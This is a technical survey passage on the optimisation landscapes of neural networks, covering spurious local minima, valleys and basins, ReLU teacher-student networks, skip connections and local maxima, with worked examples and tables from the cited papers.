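Yu and Chen's proof relies on a similar idea. According to *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020), it shows that any setting of the weights can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to reach a point from which the loss can decrease all the way to the global minimum. Yu and Chen inferred that there are no spurious minima, but this does not follow, because the small change may first raise the loss.

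Sun and colleagues illustrate the gap with one example, one hidden neuron and the activation φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8. The loss is

(1 − vφ(w))².

At v = 1, w = 1 the loss is 1. This is a local minimum because φ is never positive and v stays positive after a small change, so the prediction cannot rise above 0. Moving w to 1.1 raises the loss to 1.0025, but φ(w) is then −0.00125, and lowering v from 1 to −800 reduces the loss steadily to zero. The function therefore has both the property that Yu and Chen proved and a spurious minimum.

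Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, showed that the theorem itself is false. They had first conjectured that wide networks with increasing activations have no spurious minima, and proved it for one and two training examples. Their proof failed for three, which led them to a counterexample.

Yun and colleagues' two-neuron sigmoid example extends to any number of neurons. Take the three points with targets 0, 1 and 0, and give the network m sigmoid neurons, all with input weight 0, bias −1 and output weight 1.24/m, so that it predicts 1/3 everywhere with loss 1/3. As before, the sigmoid curves upward near −1 and the output weights are positive, so small changes to the weights and biases can't raise the middle prediction above the average of the other two. These parameters are therefore a local minimum for any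 m, including widths at which the network can fit the data exactly.

Ding and colleagues' main theorem covers networks of any width and depth whose last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation must be twice differentiable near some point where its value, slope and curvature are all non-zero. Many activations meet this condition, including the sigmoid, tanh and softplus, and every continuous function can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one that does. For all inputs except a set of zero volume, some choice of targets then creates a spurious local minimum.

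The proof sets the first layer's weights to zero, so every example gets the same prediction. Small changes to the weights can then change the predictions only by constant, linear and quadratic functions of the input, apart from negligible terms. Ding and colleagues choose the targets so that the errors are perpendicular to the functions that can be added with either sign, and the remaining functions can only raise the loss.

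The theorem needs more than d²/2 + 3d/2 examples for d inputs. Ding and colleagues consider this mild, but for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, it means more than 308,504 examples, and the training set has 60,000. The theorem also applies only to special targets, since random ones would satisfy its equations with probability zero. To relax the restriction on targets, they proved another theorem for one input, more than five examples and one hidden layer of at least N sigmoid neurons. It shows that, for generic inputs, a set of target lists with positive volume creates spurious minima. The proof merges all the neurons into one, which gives a strict minimum of a one-neuron network. This minimum survives small changes in the data, and splitting the neuron again, as Fukumizu and Amari did, produces a corresponding minimum in the wide network.

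### The way down from the plateau

Even where extra width leaves spurious minima in place, it can provide a path from them to lower loss. In the three-point network, the second neuron has input weight 0, bias 1 and output weight 0. Because its output weight is 0, its input weight and bias can change without affecting any prediction. Moving them in a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) keeps the loss at 1/3. The neuron now computes max(0, x), the same function used to show that this minimum is spurious. Raising its output weight from 0 to 1/3 then lowers the loss steadily to 5/18, or about 0.278.

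Points on the plateau are local minima only up to the halfway point, where the input weight and bias are both ½ and the neuron's corner reaches x = −1. Beyond that point, slightly increasing the output weight lowers the loss.

The path continues to a perfect fit. The first neuron still outputs 5/3 on every example, so the output bias can supply that constant instead. Lowering the neuron's output weight from 1 to 0 while raising the output bias from −1 to 2/3 leaves the predictions unchanged. Once the output weight is 0, the neuron's input weight and bias can move without affecting the predictions, and they move to (−1, 0), where the neuron computes max(0, −x). The three output lists are now independent, so changing only the output weights and output bias brings the loss down to 0.

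The same steps work for any one-hidden-layer network with at least N neurons, a continuous activation and a convex loss:

1. If the neurons' output lists are independent, change only the output weights. The loss is convex in them, so a straight path leads down to a perfect fit.
2. If they are dependent, some neuron's list is a combination of the others. Transfer its output weight to those neurons, which leaves the predictions unchanged.
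3. This neuron now has output weight 0. Move its input weights to a setting where its list is not a combination of the others, then start again. If no such setting exists, the other neurons can already produce everything the network can, and changing their output weights leads to a global minimum.

Every setting of the weights therefore has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises, meaning the network has no spurious valleys. In *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) expressed the required width through an "intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent functions that single neurons with a given activation can compute. On N training inputs, this dimension is at most N. If it is finite, a wide enough network has no spurious valleys for any data. If it is infinite, which can happen only when the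 inputs are not a finite set, some data distributions produce spurious valleys at any width. They also showed that these valleys occur only at low loss and that overparameterised networks avoid them with high probability.

Petersen and Zech introduce their textbook version of the theorem by saying that "spurious local minima do not exist" for such networks. They prove that these networks have no spurious valleys, but the three-point network shows that this is not equivalent to having no spurious local minima.

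Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, proved that a network of any depth has no suboptimal basin if its last hidden layer has at least N neurons. The result holds for any continuous activation and any convex loss, and requires only that the examples differ in some input coordinate. A basin here is a bounded, closed set of weights that has a lower loss than all the points just outside it. A strict minimum is a basin with a single point, so the result also rules out spurious strict minima.

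The proof for strict minima is short. If the output lists at a local minimum are linearly independent, the fit is perfect, by the argument from the output weights. If they are dependent, the output weights can change without affecting the loss, so the minimum is not strict.

The proof for basins is harder. Li and colleagues begin with smooth activations for which a tiny change to the weights always makes the lists independent. Some nonlinear activations don't allow this. For example, with the activation z² and no biases, every neuron's outputs on the inputs 1 and 2 are a multiple of (1, 4), so no two lists are independent. They therefore approximate the given activation by suitable ones and prove that the absence of basins carries over to the limit.

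Li and colleagues also showed that the width they require is close to the smallest possible. For any N distinct one-dimensional inputs, they found targets and a network with N − 1 hidden neurons that has a spurious strict minimum. The example uses a special activation and special targets, so narrower networks do not necessarily have bad basins. Their other main theorem allows the wide layer to come earlier, provided that the later layers do not widen and have monotone activations. Some image classifiers have had layers this wide. Li and colleagues cite VGG, whose widest layer has 3 million neurons, compared with 1.2 million training images in the ImageNet competition.

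Unlike a basin, a valley can be unbounded. Christof's function min(e^α, e^(−α) − 1) has a spurious valley to the left of its ridge but no basin there, because it keeps decreasing towards 0 as α goes to minus infinity. According to Sun and colleagues, a function without spurious valleys has no suboptimal basins, but the converse is false.

The sigmoid minimum from the counterexample can also be escaped when the network has two identical neurons. Both output weights start at 0.62. Changing them to 2.48 and −1.24 keeps their sum the same, so the loss stays at 1/3. Moving the input weights from 0 to −0.5 and −1 then lowers the loss to 0.319, because the neuron with the negative output weight contributes a curve that bends downwards. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) constructed spurious minima of the same kind in deep, wide sigmoid networks. These minima lie in connected sets that can be left along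 a path on which the loss never rises.

None of these theorems guarantees that gradient descent leaves the plateau. The gradient there is zero, so exact gradient descent does not move, however close it is to the edge.

### How the flat sets grow

Fukumizu and Amari split one neuron into two copies, which turns a critical point of a narrow network into a line of critical points of a wider one. Ding, Li and Sun classified the critical points that result from splitting a neuron into any number of copies, for smooth activations and squared error, in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). Each copy receives a share of the original output weight, and the shares add up to 1. The kind of critical point depends on these shares and on the matrix M from Fukumizu and Amari's theorem, which measures how the loss changes when the copies move apart.

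If the original point is a local minimum with non-zero loss, there are three cases in which M settles the question completely:

| dᵀMd for non-zero d | Shares that give local minima | All other shares |
|---|---|---|
| always positive | all positive | saddles |
| always negative | one positive, the rest negative | saddles |
| positive for some d, negative for others | none | saddles |

Shares such as 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2 fit neither pattern in the table, and they give a saddle whenever M is not zero. If the narrow network is at a saddle, every way of splitting the neuron also gives a saddle. Splitting a neuron is certain to produce a plateau made up entirely of local minima only if small changes to its input weights leave its outputs on the data unchanged. Extra width therefore usually replaces a minimum with a larger flat set that contains saddles, and thus paths to lower loss. *The Effects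 of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that, for ReLU networks in the teacher-student setting and under technical conditions, adding even one neuron turns a non-global minimum into a saddle.

Extra width also connects global minima that were isolated. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the narrowest network that fits the data exactly and assumes that its solution is unique except for the order of the neurons. With r neurons there are r! orderings, each an isolated global minimum. Adding one neuron is enough to connect them all. For example, one can swap neurons A and B without changing the predictions at any point by first copying A's input weights into the extra neuron, which is idle, and transferring A's output weight to it. A is now idle and can take over from B in the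 same way, and B can then take over from the extra neuron.

Extra width also multiplies the flat sets that come from narrower networks. A critical point with r different neurons gives one flat set for each way of assigning the m neurons of the wider network to the r originals, with every original used at least once. For r = 2 this makes 2^m − 2 sets, or 1,022 for ten neurons. The 2021 paper found that these sets outnumber those that make up the global minima when the network has only a few extra neurons, and the reverse when it has many. But the sets have different dimensions, so we can infer little from their number about how often training ends in one.

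### ReLU networks: more bad regions, but a smaller share

In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) divided the weight space into the same cells that He and colleagues used, according to which neurons are active on which examples. For generic inputs and squared error, they proved that most cells, by number and by volume, contain no spurious minima. Their theorems cover shallow and deep networks that are only mildly overparameterised. For one-dimensional inputs, most of the cells that the network can reach also contain global minima.

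For the three-point data, the cells that contain spurious minima can be counted exactly. Each neuron has six on/off patterns on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. A neuron that is on at exactly two of the points gives, together with the output bias, three independent conditions on the errors, so any minimum inside the cell has zero loss. A neuron that is on at one point or all three gives only two conditions, but two such neurons with different patterns together give three. A cell therefore contains spurious minima only if all its neurons that are on at any point share a pattern that covers one point or all three. The loss at these minima is 1/4 if the pattern covers one point and 1/3 otherwise. The last column of the table gives the probability that a network starts in such a cell when its input weights and biases are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

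| Hidden neurons | Cells | Cells with spurious minima | Share of cells | Share of weight space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 10 | 28% | 41% |
| 3 | 216 | 22 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 7,776 | 94 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,070 | 0.005% | 0.11% |

Each extra neuron roughly doubles the number of cells with spurious minima but multiplies the total number of cells by six. The count leaves out minima on the boundaries between cells, and training can move between cells. In experiments, Karhadkar and colleagues found that as overparameterisation increased, there was a sharp transition from many cells lacking N independent conditions on the errors to most cells having them.

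## ReLU students of ReLU teachers, 2018 to 2026: spurious minima counted and classified

Safran and Shamir proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017, conference version 2018) that ReLU networks can have spurious minima even when the loss is an average over Gaussian inputs and the targets come from a network of the same kind. They also found that gradient descent often ends at these minima. The minima do not depend on the always-on neurons in Yun and colleagues' construction or the dead neurons in other examples, since neither can occur when the inputs are Gaussian and the neurons have non-zero weights and no bias.

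### A loss with an exact formula

Their student network computes

max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, wₙ·x),

where each w is a weight vector and w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. It has no biases, and all its output weights are fixed at 1. The teacher has the same form, with k fixed weight vectors of length one that are perpendicular to each other. The loss is again half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over Gaussian inputs.

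Expanding the square leaves only averages of products of two neurons. Take two weight vectors w and v at an angle θ. Only the part of the input in the plane of w and v affects the product. In that plane the input's direction is uniform, its mean squared length is 2, and both neurons are on over an arc of π − θ radians. Integrating over this arc gives the average product

‖w‖‖v‖ × (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

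where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For two vectors of length one this is 0.5 if they point the same way, 0.159 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. The loss is a sum of such terms, so its slopes and curvatures also have exact formulas.

With one student neuron of length r and one teacher neuron, the loss is

¼r² + ¼ − r(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

The slope of the loss with respect to θ, the angle between student and teacher, is r(π − θ) sin θ / 2π. This is never negative, so descent turns the student towards the teacher. If the student points exactly opposite the teacher, descent shrinks its weights to zero, but moving them slightly from zero in any other direction lowers the loss. With two or more inputs, this network therefore has no spurious minimum.

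But the formula suggests how training could get stuck in larger networks. At 170 degrees the slope is about 50 times smaller than at 90 degrees, because the two neurons are almost never active on the same input. A student neuron that points away from a teacher neuron therefore gets almost no pull towards it, and small forces from other student neurons can hold it in place.

### Spurious minima from six neurons up

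Safran and Shamir proved that spurious minima exist when the student and teacher have the same number of neurons, from 6 to 20. They also proved it for several students with one more neuron than the teacher, the smallest being a nine-neuron student of an eight-neuron teacher. The minima remain when the input has more dimensions than the teacher has neurons. In high dimensions, they exist for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weight vectors, because such vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equally long. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

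No one had a formula for the minima themselves, so the proof starts from a point that gradient descent found. Suppose that at this point the gradient has length at most ε, the curvature is at least λ in every direction, and B bounds the third derivatives nearby. Moving a distance t in any direction then raises the loss by at least

t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance r. All points at distance r from the centre have a higher loss than the centre, so the point of lowest loss in the ball is not on its boundary and is a local minimum. The loss cannot fall to zero within such a short distance, so the minimum is spurious. Safran and Shamir computed the bounds with software that guarantees a chosen number of digits, because ordinary rounding errors would have invalidated the proof. For six neurons, λ is 0.0047, r is about 10⁻⁷ and the loss is 0.025.

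To see how often training ends at such points, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of widths up to 20.

| Teacher neurons | Runs ending at a spurious minimum, equal width | With one extra student neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

No run with two or more extra neurons ended at a spurious minimum. In the table, the benefit of a fixed number of extra neurons appears to shrink as the teacher grows. Safran and Shamir left larger networks for later work.

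These minima have much lower loss than those at the level of the best linear model. For a teacher with six perpendicular neurons, the best linear model with a constant has a loss of 0.27, about eleven times the loss at the spurious minimum. With 20 neurons, the linear model's loss is 0.91 and the average loss at the spurious minima is 0.033. So the trapped students have learned most of the nonlinear part of the target.

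### One neuron pointing the wrong way

With the teacher's vectors as the coordinate axes, the first student neuron at the six-neuron minimum has weight −0.60 on the first axis and 0.22 on each of the others. Each of the other five neurons has weight 0.99 on its own axis, 0.31 on the first axis and −0.05 on the remaining four. Those five nearly match their teacher neurons, while the first points away from its own.

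Renumbering the axes and the student neurons in the same way does not change the loss. With six neurons, there are 720 such renumberings. All of them leave the table of weights unchanged at a perfect fit, and the 120 that keep the first neuron in place also leave it unchanged at the spurious minimum. In 2019 Arjevani and Field used group theory to show that spurious minima in this setting keep much of the teacher's symmetry, which they called the principle of least symmetry breaking. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, describe the typical pattern as two blocks of neurons, interchangeable within each block. Later papers by Arjevani and Field, cited by Zimmermann and colleagues, calculated the curvatures for families of these minima and showed that adding student neurons turns only some of them into saddles.

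### Splitting a neuron

Safran and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition on the neurons' lengths, adding one neuron turns a non-global minimum into a saddle. Their proof splits a neuron w into λw and (1 − λ)w, for some λ between 0 and 1, and they supported the condition with numerical evidence. Fukumizu and Amari's test for split neurons uses the activation's second derivative, which the ReLU lacks at zero, but averaging over Gaussian inputs provides a substitute.

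Add a small vector d, perpendicular to w, to one copy and subtract it from the other. The sum of the two weight vectors does not change, so neither does the prediction on inputs where both copies are on or both are off. Only inputs where one copy is on and the other is off give a different prediction, and these lie close to the boundary w·x = 0. There the prediction rises, since max(0, a) + max(0, b) is never less than max(0, a + b). The loss therefore falls if the student's predictions near the boundary are too low, and rises if they are too high. More exactly, the change in loss is a positive multiple of the average of

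(student output − teacher output) × (d·x)²

over inputs with w·x = 0.

Averaging over all directions d gives a test that needs only lengths and angles. The test compares two totals. The student's total is the sum, over every other student neuron, of its length times the sine of its angle with w, and the teacher's total is the same sum over the teacher's neurons. If the student's total is smaller, at least one direction d lowers the loss, so the split point is a saddle. At the six-neuron minimum, the student's total is 4.94 and the teacher's is 5.26 for one of the five well-placed neurons. For the neuron that points the wrong way, they are 5.19 and 5.43. Splitting any neuron there therefore gives a saddle.

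Extra width makes the loss less regular near the global minima. At equal width, the loss is strongly convex around each global minimum. Safran and colleagues proved that with any extra neurons, points with negative curvature lie arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which no student neuron is zero. Two weaker conditions often used to prove fast convergence also fail there. One of them still holds in most directions, and they used this to prove a convergence guarantee, in a simplified setting, for gradient descent with small random perturbations. The shape of the loss around the global minima therefore does not explain why wider students train more easily. A more likely reason is that spurious minima elsewhere disappear.

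### Families of minima

Splitting neurons shows what happens to an existing minimum when the network is widened, but a wider network can also have minima that don't come from splitting. Safran and Shamir's smallest example has nine student neurons and eight teacher neurons. Two of the student neurons point away from the same teacher neuron, but in clearly different directions, so they are not copies of one neuron. Huang and colleagues searched for such minima systematically by looking for all the points where training can stop.

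The analysis replaces the weights with overlaps, which are dot products between the neurons' weight vectors. For a student with K neurons and a teacher with M, the matrix R holds the dot products of student vectors with teacher vectors, Q those of student vectors with each other, and T those of teacher vectors with each other. The overlaps determine all lengths and angles, so they determine the loss. In the limit of very small steps, the rates of change of Q and R also depend only on Q, R and T. Training therefore reduces to a system of equations whose size does not depend on the number of inputs. A teacher and student with 17 neurons each have 442 overlaps that can change, 289 in R and 153 in Q.

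Huang and colleagues solved for the resting points by dividing the student neurons into two groups, the k₁ neurons that point away from their teachers and the rest. They assumed that all neurons within a group have the same pattern of overlaps. When student and teacher have equal width, this leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns, whatever the network's size, and they solved these numerically. Each value of k₁ gives a family of minima with its own loss. In 10,000 simulated runs, the final losses clustered closely around the predicted values. With finite numbers of inputs, from 196 to 784, the clusters were broader but stayed in the same places.

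Huang and colleagues call the mechanism that holds these minima in place compensation. For a teacher vector v and z = v·x, a reversed neuron outputs max(0, −z) where the teacher outputs max(0, z). The difference is

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z,

which is a linear function. The other student neurons can supply most of it by tilting slightly towards v. In the six-neuron example, the five well-placed neurons contribute 5 × 0.31 along the first axis and the reversed neuron contributes −0.60. The sum is 0.94, and the teacher's is 1. Once the other neurons have tilted, turning the reversed neuron around would make the student overshoot, so the gradient does not turn it. With more reversed neurons, the others need to tilt further, and beyond some number the arrangement becomes unstable.

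In simulations with 12 neurons and weight vectors of fixed length, reversed neurons also appeared with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.01. They did not appear with a sigmoid-shaped activation, although that test consisted of only a few runs. Both results fit the explanation above. The difference between a neuron and its reversed copy is linear for a leaky ReLU, as it is for a ReLU, but curved for the sigmoid, and the other neurons cannot produce that curved function by tilting.

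For a teacher with 17 neurons, Huang and colleagues counted where 10,000 random starts ended at three student widths.

| Reversed neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

This table omits the other runs, about 4% at width 17 and 19% at width 18. Some probably ended with more reversed neurons, since Huang and colleagues also show minima with five and six at width 18. With one extra neuron, the family with a single reversed neuron disappears, and its equations have no stable solution. Families with two or more reversed neurons persist. At these minima the extra neuron has non-zero weights and works together with the others, so splitting a neuron or adding an idle one does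 not produce them. Both results are therefore consistent with Safran and colleagues' theorem, which covers only split neurons.

A second table in the same paper, which compares training methods, gives 77.50% for gradient descent at width 19 instead of 99.63%. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains the gap. The higher figure agrees better with the other evidence. When the output weights are also trained, 99.48% of runs succeed at width 19, and Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima with two extra neurons. At width 18, success rates in the paper's tables range from 57.50% to 64.18%, so its statement that a single extra neuron brings nearly all runs to zero loss is too strong. For this case, Safran and Shamir found 20.9% of runs at spurious minima, and Huang and colleagues found 36.9%.

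Sampling noise does not necessarily free a training run trapped in a spurious minimum. Huang and colleagues showed that gradient descent on single fresh examples follows the same path as exact gradient descent if the number of inputs is large and the step size is small enough.

### Three neurons and a trap at every width

These experiments suggest that two extra neurons are enough to avoid spurious minima, at least for perpendicular teachers of moderate size. In October 2026 Zimmermann and colleagues gave a teacher for which no number of extra neurons is enough. It has two inputs and three neurons with output weight 1 and unit weight vectors at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For every student with three or more neurons, the loss has a spurious minimum with positive output weights.

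At width three the minimum is close to a reversed copy of the teacher.

| Teacher direction | Opposite direction | Student direction | Student neuron's output weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 190.1° | 1.39 |
| 150° | 330° | 319.9° | 1.00 |
| 240° | 60° | 65.4° | 0.60 |

An exactly reversed copy would differ from the teacher by a linear function whose weight vector is the sum of the teacher's three vectors. The three nearly cancel, leaving a sum of length 0.52, so the reversed copy's loss is only half of 0.52², or 0.134. Small rotations and changes of length lower the loss to about 0.0042, where training stops. The best linear model with a constant has a loss of 0.22, so this minimum approximates the teacher well, but it is not global.

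Zimmermann and colleagues improved on Safran and Shamir's method by bounding the curvature from below throughout a small box around the point, so they did not need third derivatives. If the curvature is positive everywhere in the box and the gradient at its centre is almost zero, the box contains exactly one local minimum. They did the arithmetic with exact fractions. The loss at this minimum is not zero because the student and teacher compute different functions. The teacher's output has a kink along the line in the input plane where its first neuron switches on. No student neuron switches on along that line, so the student's output has no kink there.

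For wider students they split the third neuron into several copies. The test based on lengths and angles now gives the opposite result. The student's total is 2.11 and the teacher's is 2.00, so the student's predictions near the third neuron's boundary are too high and moving the copies apart raises the loss. With two inputs, only one line is perpendicular to the neuron's weights, so there is no other direction d to check. The split point is therefore still a local minimum for any number of copies. It is flat because weight can move from one copy to another without changing the loss.

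This trap depends on which neuron is split. The totals are 1.27 and 1.58 for the first neuron and 1.65 and 1.80 for the second, so splitting either one gives a saddle. In a student with 100 neurons, the minimum from the proof has 98 neurons pointing in exactly the same direction. The theorem does not give the size of the region from which training would reach this minimum, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how often training ends there.

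They did prove that neurons must coincide in this way at any critical point of a wide student with two inputs and positive output weights. Such a student has at most twice as many different directions as the teacher has neurons, so a student with 100 neurons and a teacher with three can have only six. Teachers with three neurons can reach this limit. Place three teacher neurons with output weight 2 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and give a student six neurons with output weight 1, in these three directions and their opposites. Since

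2 max(0, z) = max(0, z) + max(0, −z) + z

and the three vectors add up to zero, the linear terms cancel and the student fits the teacher exactly.

### What a linear skip connection removes

In Zimmermann and colleagues' networks, a skip connection carries the input past the hidden layer by adding a learned linear function b·x to the output. The teacher may have one too. Their main theorem covers teachers with positive output weights whose weight vectors all lie in one plane, for any number of inputs. If the student has a skip connection and is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights fits the teacher exactly. Earlier theorems on networks with skip connections guaranteed only that local minima do no worse than the best linear model.

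The proof rests on the identity

max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

A ReLU network is therefore the sum of a network with activation |z|/2 and a linear function. The first part has the same value at x and −x, and the second changes sign. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to be x or −x, so the product of the two parts averages to zero and the loss splits into two separate terms. Without a skip connection it equals

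(loss of the |z|/2 networks) + ⅛‖s − t‖²,

where s is the sum of the student's weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, and t is the same sum for the teacher. At both spurious minima above, the second term is tiny. It accounts for about 0.0005 of the loss of 0.025 in the six-neuron example, and about 0.0001 of 0.0042 in the three-neuron one. The student gets the linear part almost right by rotating its neurons, and the rotation spoils the |z|/2 part.

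With a skip connection, the second term becomes half the squared distance between b and the value that cancels the linear error. Training can bring this term to zero by changing b alone, leaving only the loss of the |z|/2 networks. Reversing a neuron does not change |z|, so it no longer adds to the loss. In the three-neuron example, the student can turn its neurons to exactly 180, 330 and 60 degrees and supply the missing linear function through b.

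Zimmermann and colleagues still had to show that the |z|/2 network has no spurious minima for these teachers. They first showed that any local minimum where a student neuron has output weight zero fits the teacher perfectly. Otherwise, that neuron could turn to a direction where a small output weight lowers the loss. They then showed that at a local minimum with non-negative output weights, all active student neurons lie in the space spanned by the teacher's weight vectors. This holds with or without a skip connection, and for planar teachers it reduces the problem to angles in a plane.

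Since reversing a neuron has no effect, each neuron there corresponds to a line through the origin. Zimmermann and colleagues added the student's weights on each line and subtracted the teacher's. They proved that, at a spurious minimum, all student neurons would have to lie on different lines, with exactly one teacher line between each pair of neighbours. A student wider than its teacher has too many lines for this. When the widths are equal, the lines can alternate, but the proof rules out a minimum by giving an explicit direction in which the loss curves downwards. The relevant equation also describes a thin elastic ring bent by forces where the student and teacher lines meet it.

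Zimmermann and colleagues found much of the mathematics with generative AI, and Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, has verified all their theorems. An AI-assisted search produced the argument for equal widths as a long trigonometric calculation. The team repeatedly tried and failed to turn it into a proof that a person could read, so the paper gives the direction and the key inequality and leaves the rest to Lean.

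The theorem does not cover the minima that Safran and Shamir found, because six or more perpendicular vectors cannot all lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary, but their argument relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions. The theorem also does not cover minima with negative student output weights or networks with more than one hidden layer, and it does not prove that gradient descent converges.

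For finite data, they proved a weaker version that covers only settings whose loss is the lowest within a fixed radius. If the sample represents the Gaussian distribution accurately enough for that radius, every such setting with non-negative output weights fits the data exactly. A finite sample could still have spurious minima whose loss is the lowest only within a smaller radius.

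## Local maxima of the loss, 2017 to 2026

With squared error, the loss has no local maxima if the network adds a trainable bias to its output, whatever the activation. Without that bias, activations can create local maxima, but only where every neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero on every training example.

### Changing one output weight

Take a network of any depth with a linear output layer, and change only one output weight. Let z₁, …, z_N be the outputs of its hidden neuron on the N examples, and r₁, …, r_N the network's errors. Adding t to the weight changes each error from rₖ to rₖ + tzₖ, so the loss becomes

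½ Σ rₖ² + t Σ rₖzₖ + ½t² Σ zₖ².

The second derivative is Σ zₖ², the sum of the neuron's squared outputs. If the neuron has a non-zero output on even one example, the loss is an upward-opening parabola in the weight, so moving the weight in at least one direction raises the loss. So at a local maximum, every neuron in the last hidden layer must output zero on every example.

An output bias behaves like the weight of a neuron that always outputs 1, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to the bias is N. Because N is positive, a network with a trainable output bias has no local maxima. The rent formula has none for the same reason. The choice of activation makes no difference because the network adds the output bias after applying the activation.

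Weight decay also rules out local maxima, even without a bias, because the penalty adds a positive constant to the second derivative in every output weight. In the three-weight linear network, however, the same penalty created a spurious minimum. Without weight decay, the bias argument needs a loss that curves upwards everywhere. With absolute error, targets of 0 and 1 and a dead ReLU network whose output bias is ½, small changes to the bias leave the loss at 1, so the point is a flat local maximum.

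In the two-weight ReLU network, the second derivative in w₂ is max(0, w₁)², and all the local maxima indeed have w₁ ≤ 0. With an output bias c the loss is

½(w₂ · max(0, w₁) + c − 1)².

On the old plateau, where w₁ is negative and c is 0, the slope in c is now −1, so the plateau no longer contains critical points. Spurious minima can still exist after the change. For example, with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 1 and 2, there is one with a dead neuron and c = 1.5, where the loss is 0.25. Changing c to 1.6 raises the loss to 0.26, and small changes to the other weights don't affect it, but w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = 0 fit both examples exactly.

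### Networks without an output bias

Zhou and Liang used the plateau in their two-example network to show that ReLU networks can have local maxima.

Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) proved in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* that, for networks with one hidden layer and squared error, a point can be a local maximum only if every hidden neuron outputs zero on every example. The theorem covers any activation with one slope for positive inputs and a different one for negative inputs. The proof uses the output-weight argument, which also holds at the activation's corner because the loss is always smooth in the output weights.

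For a leaky ReLU, the condition is stricter than for a ReLU. If the training inputs span the input space, a leaky neuron outputs zero on all of them only when all its input weights are zero. Local maxima can still exist there. For example, take the inputs 1 and −1, both with target 1, and a single neuron with input weight w, output weight v and a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs. At w = 0 and v = 1, the loss is 1. Changing v has no effect, and moving w to 0.1 or −0.1 lowers the loss to 0.915. All points with w = 0 and v > 0 are therefore local maxima, and the loss is not differentiable at them. If v is negative instead, the points with w = 0 are spurious local minima. Without the activation, the loss is 1 + (vw)², which has no local maxima or spurious minima.

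Smooth activations can create ridges as well. Ding and colleagues state a lemma for smooth activations and no output bias, according to which a point is a local maximum only if the loss is constant around it. They add that this extends to any width, any depth and any convex loss. The activation z² contradicts the lemma as stated. With one example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is

½(vw² − 1)².

At w = 0 and v = 1 the loss is 0.5. Moving w to 0.1 or −0.1 lowers it to 0.490, and changing v alone leaves it at 0.5, so this is a local maximum although the loss is not constant nearby. The lemma still holds for a hidden layer of tanh neurons, because reversing a small change to the input weights reverses the change in the predictions, and at least one of the two changes raises the loss unless the predictions stay the same. A sigmoid's output is never zero, so a network with a sigmoid hidden layer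 has no local maxima. The error in the lemma affects Ding and colleagues' classification of split neurons only at points where every hidden neuron outputs zero on all the data. By the output-weight argument, every other critical point is either a local minimum or a saddle.

### Curvature in all the weights

Two earlier proofs for piecewise linear activations use the curvature in every weight instead of only the output weights. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) gives one of them as a by-product of a faster training method. If all the weights outside one layer are fixed, the network's output is linear in that layer's weights as long as no neuron crosses a corner of its activation. A loss that is convex in the output is then convex in those weights too, so none of its second derivatives in individual weights is negative. The same holds for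 every layer.

The sum of these second derivatives over all the weights is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and equals the sum of the curvatures in a full set of perpendicular directions. Since this sum is not negative, the curvatures cannot all be negative. Botev and colleagues concluded that a network with piecewise linear activations has no strict local maximum where the loss is differentiable, and that any maximum outside a constant region must be a sharp one at a corner.

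Because their network's output layer is linear, the output-weight argument also rules out strict local maxima at corners, for any activation. A convex function of one variable can have a local maximum only where it is constant, so at any local maximum, small changes to an output weight leave the loss unchanged. Their network also includes biases, so under squared error it has no local maxima at all. Their plots of the loss along two random directions show sharp ridges, but a peak in a two-dimensional slice need not be a peak in the full weight space.

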